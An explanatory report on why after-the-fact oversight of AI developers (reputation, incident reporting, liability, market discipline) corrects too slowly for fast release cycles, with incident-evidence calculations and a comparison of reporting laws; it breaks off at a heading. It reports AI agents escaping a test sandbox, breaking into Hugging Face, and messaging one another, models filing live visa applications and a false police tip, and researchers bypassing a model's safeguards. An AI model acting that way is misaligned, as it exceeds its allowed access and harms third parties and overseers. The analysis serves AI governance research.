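# AI oversight mechanisms that correct too slowly for decision deadlines

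## What long-run correction is, and which AI decisions cannot wait for it

Societies deal with unsafe products largely after someone has been hurt. Somebody works out why, and the maker loses customers, pays damages or goes out of business. Over many years, careful makers tend to outlast careless ones. A process that rewards or removes actors according to outcomes, so that the safer or more accurate ones prevail over time, is a selection mechanism. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face several of these mechanisms, but they make some of their most important decisions within weeks, and it is far from obvious that such slow processes can influence those decisions.

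Suppose one of two restaurants on a street has a careless kitchen. It serves 40 meals a night and makes one diner in a thousand ill, or about one every 25 days. If one victim in four correctly blames the restaurant (the others suspect something else they ate) and customers stop coming after six complaints, the restaurant can trade for roughly 600 days. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. A correct prediction that the bad restaurant will eventually close doesn't help a visitor choose where to eat tonight.

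The visitor faces a decision deadline, the last moment at which information can still change a given decision. The correction time runs from the start of a risky activity until a mechanism has changed it. If the correction time extends past the deadline, the mechanism is too late for this visitor but may still work well for later ones.

### Four mechanisms and two effects

Four mechanisms matter most for AI developers. Reputation is what customers, employees, journalists and officials believe about a developer's past conduct, and it affects who will buy from the company, work for it or trust its assurances. Incident reporting gathers accounts of harms and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) so that others can find the causes and fix them. It carries no penalty by itself, and its effect depends on who reads the reports. Liability means that a court can order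 a developer to pay for damage it has caused. Market discipline is the financial pressure on a developer when customers cancel, investors sell or lenders charge more.

None of these mechanisms is inherently slow. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with covert limits on some of its capabilities. AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it had backed down by the following afternoon (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The critics were objecting to a choice the company had made at launch, so they didn't have to wait for an injury and then trace its cause, as they would have with a rare failure deep inside a model.

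A mechanism can influence behaviour in two ways. Once a harm has appeared and its cause is known, people can learn from it and make a better-informed decision next time. The prospect of a later penalty or reward can also change behaviour now, which is the anticipation effect. A careless cook who expects to lose the restaurant in two years may start washing the chopping boards tonight, before anyone has complained.

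Delay reduces the deterrent effect of long-run correction much less than it reduces its value for learning. Let *L* be the size of a penalty, *p* the chance that it ever falls on the developer responsible, *T* the delay in years and *r* the developer's yearly discount rate. The penalty's deterrent effect on a decision today is then about *p* × *L* × e^(−*rT*). With a five-year delay and a discount rate of 10%, the last factor is 0.61, so the delay removes only about two fifths of the deterrent. A one-in-ten chance of tracing the harm to its source would remove nine tenths. But a lesson learned in five years cannot inform a release planned for next month, however certain it is that the lesson will be learned.

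The optimistic reading of that sum depends heavily on *r*. A company that thinks the next two years will settle its fate might discount at closer to 100% a year, in which case a penalty five years away keeps less than 1% of its weight. Whatever the discount rate, fear of a penalty gives a developer a reason to look for dangers in its model, but not the means to find them. If the available tests cannot find a flaw, even a well-motivated company will release the flawed model. Fear of a penalty can also lead a developer to keep incidents quiet.

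### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can still steer a technology early in its life, but they know too little about its harms then to justify doing so. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that this knowledge comes late because young technologies keep changing, and their effects show only after firms have built them into products, deployed them at scale and embedded them in social and economic life. Collingridge's remedy was to proceed by small, flexible steps from which people could learn quickly and cheaply.

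In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version of the problem that is specific to AI policy, an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so quickly, lawmakers risk entrenching ineffective policies if they respond early, but may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. The report is about California's Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time). The law lets companies design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and gives public bodies powers to check their claims. It aims to ease the dilemma by producing evidence sooner.

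The two dilemmas overlap, but for Collingridge the danger of waiting is entrenchment, whereas the Carnegie report gives as much weight to the danger of acting too soon. AI also differs from Collingridge's 1980 account in two ways. First, a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off in an afternoon, which nobody can do with a motorway network, so a single model can stay easy to control for much longer than his account would suggest. Second, by the time people understand an AI model, its maker may already have replaced it, whereas in Collingridge's account people who learn about a technology late are at least learning about the one still in use.

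Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that review falls behind as AI use grows because another output costs almost nothing to produce, while reviewing a disputed one still takes a person's attention. The essay suggests asking which arrangements for reviewing, stopping and correcting a system would also grow if its use rose a hundredfold. The same question applies to the four mechanisms. More use produces evidence faster, but it does not add courts or investigators.

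### How often developers replace their models

The release records of Anthropic and of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, show the pace fairly exactly. The table's dates for Opus, Anthropic's main series of large models for most of the period, come from the company's *Release notes*. The dates for OpenAI's leading general model come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (GPT-5.4), AI News Today (GPT-5.5), OpenAI's *Changelog* (GPT-5.6 and GPT-6), and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (GPT-6.2).

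| Anthropic | Released | Days since previous | OpenAI | Released | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | – | GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 |
| Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 57 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 |
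| Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | 60 | | | |

The average gap between releases is 60 days at Anthropic and 64 at OpenAI. Anthropic's figure counts only the Opus line. The company also released the more capable Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and including them reduces its average gap to 43 days. This pace is not entirely new, since OpenAI released successive versions of its specialised coding model in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, 65 and 78 days apart.

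A new version number does not always mean an entirely new model, and some of what people learn about one version probably holds for the next, though how much is hard to tell from outside. Old models also remain available for a while. GPT-5.5 stayed in ChatGPT for 174 days before OpenAI retired it there on 14 October 2026, and Releasebot gives 23 December as the target for retiring GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chat, 167 days after its release. Developers can still use GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's programming interface, but for most ChatGPT users a leading model lasts between five and six months. At the pace of these releases, about ten new models would come out in the 600 days it took the careless restaurant to earn its bad name.

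### Five decisions and their deadlines

Outside evidence is least likely to arrive in time for the decision to start a training run. Developers do not publish when runs begin, so outsiders have to infer how long the decision stays open. When a developer releases a new model every two months, work on the next one has very likely started before the public can use the current one. The decision probably stays open for a few weeks while staff settle the data, budget and hardware. The developer can reverse it later by stopping the run and deleting the result, but it cannot recover the computing time already used, and stopping becomes harder as that time grows.

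Using a model inside the company leaves the least time for correction. Staff can put a model to work on the day it becomes useful, before any customer, insurer or court has a record of it. Even a limited release to outsiders can keep the evidence in few hands. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview under strictly limited distribution since early April 2026, and a version for general use followed only in June. A company can cut off its own staff's access within minutes, but the effects of what the model has already done may be permanent. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list models gaining unauthorised access to external databases among the risks that are now documented rather than hypothetical. An AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, can make several decisions without a break, as Stanford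 Law School's essay points out, and the moment for stepping in may have passed before anyone sees the result.

Public release allows more time, usually some weeks between a finished model and general access. OpenAI first opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, announcing it two months after GPT-5.5, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. General release followed on 9 July, after a preview of about two weeks. Developers sometimes extend this period themselves, as OpenAI did when it slowed GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

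A developer can also withdraw a release if the model runs on computers it controls. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it for all users on 12 June after a US government export-control order that day, and restored access on 1 July. The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then found that other models, including much weaker ones, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but if its finding is right, the authorities forced the model's withdrawal three days after release, on evidence that took more than two weeks to assess,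 and the danger was smaller than they had feared. Users also keep whatever they obtained before a withdrawal.

Publishing a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, is the only decision on the list that nobody can reverse. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, alter it and pass it on. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that wanted to run and customise models on their own equipment. A developer can take as long as it likes before publishing. Once others have copied the files, an order like the one of 12 June could stop further official downloads but could not recall the copies. Evidence of danger that arrives a week later may help people defend themselves against the model and may change what the developer publishes next.

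The last decision belongs to a regulator, and the time available for it depends on which instrument the regulator uses. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed a framework under which companies voluntarily let agencies check powerful models before launch. The government went further with GPT-5.6, and Quartz (2026) reported that it ended up with a curated list of who could have access. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI accepted the limited preview but objected to such a process as a long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users. These checks have to fit into the weeks before a launch. Officials can issue emergency orders within days after a launch and lift them almost as quickly. The controls on Fable 5, for example, lasted 18 days.

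Legislators have much longer to decide, and the laws they produce are harder to undo. A year after Senate Bill 53 passed, California still had to settle which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. A legislature can in principle amend any of this, but Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect the early choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. New York and Illinois have already taken up similar frameworks. At the current pace, Anthropic and OpenAI would each release about six more leading models in the time California took to reach this point.

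## How to calculate the time a mechanism needs

Correction time has five stages. Exposure lasts from the start of the risky activity until it does some harm. Detection lasts until somebody notices the harm, and attribution until they trace it to its cause. Judgment lasts until somebody with the power to act decides what to do, and remedy until the fix takes effect. The stages can overlap, but adding their lengths gives a rough estimate of the total. Halving a stage that takes a tenth of the total therefore saves only about a twentieth.

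The figures for medicines are unusually good because researchers have reconstructed the dates for hundreds of them. According to *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, the median time from an anti-obesity drug's launch to the first report of the harm was ten years. For re-uptake inhibitors, one class of these drugs, it was 5.5 years, and withdrawal followed a median of one year later. Halving the time regulators took to act on that class would have saved about six months out of six and a half years, while halving the time doctors took to spot the reactions would have saved nearly three years.

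*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* gives the extreme cases among medicines withdrawn after deaths. People were using ethyl nitrite by 1850, but the first report of a death came in 1977. For other drugs, the delay came after detection. The first reported death from phenobarbital was in 1929, but Sweden did not withdraw it until 1985, so better detection would hardly have helped.

A recent case involving AI was much faster, and the slow stage was the remedy. On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, entered an active construction closure on a Californian freeway. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways six days later. Attribution took no time because everyone could see whose cars they were. But similar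 incidents in May had already led to a restriction, a nationwide pause in freeway rides and a set of fixes. Waymo gradually resumed the rides from late July, and its cars kept entering construction zones. Acting overnight in November would have saved less than a week, whereas a fix that worked in May would have made the second order unnecessary.

### How quickly incidents become evidence

Waiting for enough incidents to tell a dangerous system from a safe one is often the hardest part to speed up. Suppose a safe AI system causes one serious incident a year on average (*a* = 1), an unsafe one causes three (*b* = 3), and incidents occur at random. An investigator starts with even odds that the system in use is unsafe and wants odds of 20:1 before acting.

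An incident is three times as likely to come from an unsafe system, so each one multiplies the odds by *b*/*a* = 3. Quiet periods count the other way, because an unsafe system is less likely to stay quiet. A full year without incidents multiplies the odds by e^(−(*b* − *a*)), or about 0.14. After *t* years and *n* incidents, the two effects together give

ln(odds) = ln(starting odds) + *n* ln(*b*/*a*) − (*b* − *a*)*t*.

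If the system really is unsafe, *n* averages *bt*, so the logarithm of the odds rises each year by an average of

*b* ln(*b*/*a*) − *b* + *a*.

This is the information rate, in nats per year. Statisticians know it as the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the two hypotheses. As *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains, the log-likelihood ratio (the running total of evidence) drifts upwards on average at this rate when the second hypothesis is true, and drifts downwards when the first is. Drug-safety monitors use the same model of incidents. The test set out in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* compares a normal rate of adverse events with a fixed multiple of it. The time needed follows by division:

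expected time ≈ ln(target odds / starting odds) / information rate.

In the example, the information rate is 3 ln 3 − 2, or 1.30 nats a year, and ln 20 is 3.00, so the investigator needs about 2.3 years. The true average is longer, up to 3.2 years, because evidence arrives one whole incident at a time and the last incident usually carries the odds past the target. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) contains a proof that any test which wrongly condemns at most a share α of safe systems needs, on average, at least ln(1/α) divided by the information rate. With α at one in twenty, this minimum is also 2.3 years, so no other analysis of the same incidents can meet that error limit in less time on average.

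An investigator who would act at odds of 5:1 that the system is unsafe needs 1.2 years. One who requires 20:1 but initially thinks the system is ten times as likely to be safe as unsafe needs 4.1 years. Clearing a safe system to the same 20:1 standard takes 3.3 years, a year longer than condemning an unsafe one. Regulators sometimes act without strong proof. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that the supporting evidence in 72% of cases consisted of anecdotal reports.

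Heavier use also shortens the wait but does not reduce the harm. If ten times as many people use the system, incidents arrive ten times as fast and the wait falls from 2.3 years to 84 days. The investigator still sees about seven serious incidents before reaching the target.

Counting near misses can reduce both the wait and the harm, but it helps much less if careful and careless developers have them at similar rates. Suppose near misses are thirty times as frequent as serious incidents, with 30 a year from a safe system and 90 from an unsafe one. The information rate is also thirty times as high, so the investigator needs about 28 days, during which an unsafe system causes on average only 0.2 serious incidents. If an unsafe system instead has only 50% more near misses than a safe one, 45 a year against 30, the information rate falls to a twelfth and the wait grows to about 11 months. Counting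 the serious incidents as well would reduce the wait to eight months.

### What remains after a record reset

All these times assume that the system stays the same while the evidence builds up. If evidence about one model doesn't carry over to its replacement, the investigator has to reach the target within one model's lifetime, between 60 days and six months at the current pace of releases. The table shows the odds typically reached by then for an unsafe system, starting from even odds.

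| Evidence counted | Yearly rate, safe and unsafe | Nats per year | Time to 20:1 | Odds after 6 months | Odds after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 1 and 3 | 1.30 | 2.3 years | 1.9:1 | 1.2:1 |
| Near misses, ratio 3 | 30 and 90 | 38.9 | 28 days | past 20:1 | past 20:1 |
| Near misses, ratio 1.5 | 30 and 45 | 3.25 | 11 months | 5.1:1 | 1.7:1 |

The evidence from serious incidents reaches 20:1 within six months only if a model causes four of them in that time, or three in the first 55 days. About 7% of unsafe models do so. The other 93% go out of service before the investigator reaches the target.

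Assuming a complete reset is too pessimistic if successive models share data, methods and staff, but even a partial reset can limit how strong the evidence becomes. Suppose half of the accumulated evidence still applies after each six-monthly replacement, and every replacement is as unsafe as the last. If the investigator counts only serious incidents, the typical odds level off below 4:1, however long the investigation lasts. They would reach 20:1 only if about 78% of the evidence carried over each time, or 93% if models were replaced every 60 days.

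Carrying evidence over from an old system can delay the discovery that a new one is unsafe. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that the more data engineers had on the old system, the more slowly their estimate moves to the new one's true failure rate. Suppose the evidence on a safe model has put the odds that it is safe at 20:1, and its successor is unsafe. An investigator who transfers the whole record must shift the odds twice as far as one who starts afresh, which takes 4.6 years. The paper recommends estimating how much the redesign should have changed the old system's reliability, which only expert judgment can supply. This seems right in principle for AI models, but outsiders usually know little about what has changed.

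Evidence about a developer stays useful for longer than evidence about a model. If a careless company keeps releasing models that cause three serious incidents a year, 2.3 years is enough to identify the company, though it will have released about 14 models by then. That evidence may be enough for a court or an insurer judging the company as a whole. It is much less useful to a customer choosing between two new models, especially if the company's models differ a lot.

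### The rule of three

Many safety records contain no incidents. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the probability that it completes *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* reaches ln 20, or about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This rule of three is a special case of the incident formula. If we compare the hypothesis that a system never fails with the hypothesis that it fails at rate *p*, each trial without a failure gives about *p* nats of evidence for the first, and about 3/*p* such trials bring even odds to 20:1.

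Medical writers have discussed the rule since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and adds that it matters how thoroughly researchers looked for the effect. A trial that never tested patients' livers will have found no liver damage, even if the drug caused it.

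A short record with no failures can be weak evidence, even if it is accurate. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), robot skills had to pass an exam of 100 attempts at a task without a safety abort. A clean result left an upper bound of 3.6% on the true abort rate (the paper uses a slightly stricter interval than the rule of three), and a skill with a true abort rate of 1% would pass 37% of the time. The researchers then gave four borderline cases 300 further attempts. Two of the original verdicts were correct, and one was probably due to bad luck. The exam could not settle the fourth case, a skill that aborted about once in a hundred attempts.

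AI agents add a further gap between tests and real use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that clean test results describe single attempts, whereas the risk after release comes from a series of many attempts. Suppose 3,000 clean trials have shown that an agent completes some dangerous task at most once in a thousand attempts. An agent with that maximum success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. The risk also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress. If a task has three steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, and any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, only one run in a thousand succeeds. An agent that can resume from the last completed step needs about 30 attempts at individual steps, on average, to finish the task.

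### How many miles would show that driverless cars are safe?

The best-known use of the rule of three is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, the American research organisation. It calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

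That was the easiest version to test, because it assumed perfect performance. Measuring a death rate of about the human level to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of showing it would take 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for the same fleet. If they were only 5% safer, the test would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. The human death rate also changes over time, and had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them to the public.

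At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND study's first answer. By the company's own comparison, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over that distance, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that also found a large gap, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, over about 50 million miles.

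With a gap that large, evidence on injury crashes builds up quickly. At Waymo's figures, the information rate for these crashes is 1.9 nats per million miles, so about 1.5 million miles would bring the odds to 20:1 that its cars do better than people. Reaching the same odds for serious injuries would take about 18 million miles. If Waymo's cars reduced the 2013 death rate by 82%, as they do injury crashes, they would need about 540 million miles to show it, twice what they have driven. Waymo states that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

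The study's pessimistic conclusion about testing before release has held up well. Waymo gathered most of its evidence by running a taxi service, so the proof that its cars cause fewer injuries came after the decision to put them on the road. The company's comparison is also limited to surface streets, while the November order concerned freeways. The regulator was acting on near misses, which caused no collisions or injuries and so would not have shown up in the crash rates anyway.

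Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because each release has too few on its own. Pooling is a reasonable way to judge the service so far, but no one can tell from the pooled figure whether last week's software update was safe. Waymo relies on checks before each release for that.

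### When the assumptions fail

The formula treats incidents as independent, but incidents involving copies of the same software often aren't. The three cars in the Californian construction zone could count as three incidents or one. In the worked example, three separate incidents would move even odds to 27:1 (before allowing for quiet time), which is enough for a verdict, while one shared fault would move them only to 3:1. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a single flaw can produce hundreds of failures in an afternoon. Clean records have the same problem. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 related responses can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. If they come from 100 users with 20 responses each, and results for the same user have a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction for clustered samples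 reduces them to the equivalent of about 420 independent responses.

The investigator in the example also knew how often a safe system causes incidents, but nobody knows this for new AI models. A mistake about this rate can reverse the conclusion. With *a* set at 1 and *b* at 3, the evidence drifts towards "unsafe" whenever there are more than 1.8 incidents a year. If better record-keeping doubles a safe system's recorded incidents to two a year, the investigator will eventually conclude that it is unsafe.

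*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the designers of an American vaccine-monitoring system tested their method on two kinds of whooping-cough vaccine. The older kind seemed to carry a lower risk of seizures than the newer one, although earlier studies had suggested the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had been changing over the years, most likely because data collection had improved.

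Incomplete reporting adds the most to the time a mechanism needs. A review of 37 studies, cited in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. If the same share of AI incidents went unreported for safe and unsafe systems alike, the 2.3 years in the example would become about 39. The problem is worse if careless developers report a smaller share of their incidents than careful ones. If a careful developer has one incident a year and reports it, while a careless one has three and reports a third of them, both will show one a year, and the investigator won't be able to tell them apart however long the wait.

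Late reports cause a milder version of the same problem, because the most recent months always look safer than they were. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* corrected for this by estimating what share of each month's cases had reached the records so far. That estimate depended on knowing how the health data usually arrived, and no comparable history exists for AI incidents.

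### Why the first catastrophe comes without a record

For events that have never happened, the calculation can be misleading as well as slow. With no incidents, *n* is zero, so the only term in the formula that changes is −(*b* − *a*)*t*, which always favours the safer hypothesis. The record therefore looks better every year until the first catastrophe, and looks best just before it, however great the true danger is.

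An investigator may start with even odds on whether a system is unsafe, with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, or safe, with a 0.01% chance. Twenty years without a catastrophe move the odds only to 1.2:1 in favour of "safe". A catastrophe then multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by a hundred, bringing them to 82:1, which is enough for a verdict. Nearly all the evidence therefore arrives with the harm it should have prevented. A society can withstand the first few ordinary accidents and learn from them, but it may not be able to withstand even one catastrophe of this kind.

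Tests can supply some of the missing evidence. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method that continually updates an upper bound on the chance of meeting a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. Testing stops once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. In its simplest form, the method assumes that test inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the guarantee is weakest for circumstances the testers never thought to sample. The rule of three also applies, so testers would need at least three million inputs to bring the bound below one in a million.

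The other possible source of evidence is smaller failures with the same causes. If a catastrophe needs several safeguards to fail together, the safeguards will probably fail separately many times first, and each failure is a near miss that somebody could record. If the catastrophe has a cause unrelated to everyday faults, counting even a large number of near misses will not reveal that cause.

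## Incident reporting and investigation

A near miss becomes evidence only if somebody recognises it, records it and tells people who can act on it. Someone then has to find the cause, fix it and warn other developers who may have the same problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both near misses and harmful events as incidents, but notes that by July 2025 there was no consensus on what an AI incident is. The definition matters because most reporting deadlines start only when a company knows it has had an incident.

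### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case so far occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

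The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except for 11 June, which comes from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Willison (2026) turned that talk into a timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since 8 May |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet and fails | 0 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an internal team notices | 18 |
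| 11 June | OpenAI starts training a new, "highly persistent" research model | 34 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test run continue | 50 |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage | 57 |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs | 60 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 64–66 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in | 73 |
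| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | 110 |

OpenAI's list of events starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file somewhere it had no reason to. Counting from that day instead of 8 May adds 18 days to each interval.

OpenAI made at least four decisions before it understood the warning. It started the training run of 11 June about 16 days after the internal team's sighting, and the new model could read messages that earlier agents had left for one another. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the staff on call traced the alert to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders treated the outage as a security problem because they found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. They repaired the flaw they knew about and restarted the tests two days later, and the agents were back on the internet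 the day after that. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people leading that response did not know how significant the messages between agents were.

The fourth decision was the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, 11 days before OpenAI discovered that the model had taken part in the break-in. Nobody could consider that information before the release. It might not have changed the decision, because the public version had safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the tests.

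OpenAI learned what had happened partly from its victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI told Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found while investigating a separate alert. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

About 55 of the 73 days before OpenAI made the connection came after its own staff had first seen something wrong. Once it made the connection, OpenAI disclosed its role within a day, stopped all training and use of the research model within five days, and published its full report after 37 days. A faster investigation could therefore have saved at most a few weeks at the end, when the harm was already done. Acting on the May sighting might have prevented the break-in. That looks easier in hindsight than it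 was, because models often cheat in training and the June alert came from a test designed to make models hack. Still, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The lessons did arrive in time for one important decision, the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI released it 45 days after making the connection and eight days after the reports. In between, it delayed its main training runs and tightened the isolation of its test environments.

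Anthropic has had similar delays. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the live State Department website. It submitted the first in May and the rest in August. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the department on 8 October, about five months after the first application. In July, another of its models sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder, and Anthropic contacted them in early October. In both cases, most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic noticed the problem.

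### Reporting laws and their deadlines

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, defends compulsory disclosure as the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that this definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm. The least demanding of these three requires bodily injury, and the most demanding requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes this catastrophic threshold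 as the basis of New York's obligations.

Incident-reporting laws differ more in their deadlines than in their definitions. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes incident reports and quarterly summaries to regulators under Senate Bill 53 as parts of a continuous feedback loop. A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

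The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

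| Rules | What has to be reported | First deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Injury, catastrophe, or certain deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | A yearly report from a state office |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious harm and, under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | Nothing routinely, since reports go to regulators in confidence |
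| US federal process | Any incident involving a company's models | "Immediately" | Not yet settled |

The federal process is the newest and the vaguest. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's framework for checking models before release contained no standard for reporting incidents publicly. Anthropic's disclosures changed the government's position within weeks. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, announced that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, calling this "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement named no penalty for companies that don't comply.

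A few days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to design the reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance for incidents during training and testing. It covers any significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the controls its operator has set, whether or not it affects outsiders. It also covers near misses, which no state law does. The agencies ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

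None of the deadlines in the table would have shortened the 73 days. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, New York's when the developer determines that one has happened, and the EU code's when the developer knows that its model was involved. For the Hugging Face break-in, all three would have started on or around 20 July, and OpenAI had disclosed the break-in publicly by 21 July.

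A duty to report near misses would have applied much earlier. If the clock had started with the sighting around 26 May, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 29 May and a 15-day deadline on 10 June, a day before the new training run began. If it had started with the alert of 27 June, the 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, well before the tests resumed, and the 15-day deadline on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in. When events move this fast, 15 days is too long for a warning meant to prevent an incident.

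The reporting duty would have helped only if someone had recognised the near miss, and even OpenAI's own incident leaders did not get usable information about the May sighting. The anticipation effect could matter more here than the reports themselves, because a company that expects to answer for near misses needs a system for spotting and escalating them. OpenAI began building one for this kind of misbehaviour only after the break-in.

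### Why California did not require a report

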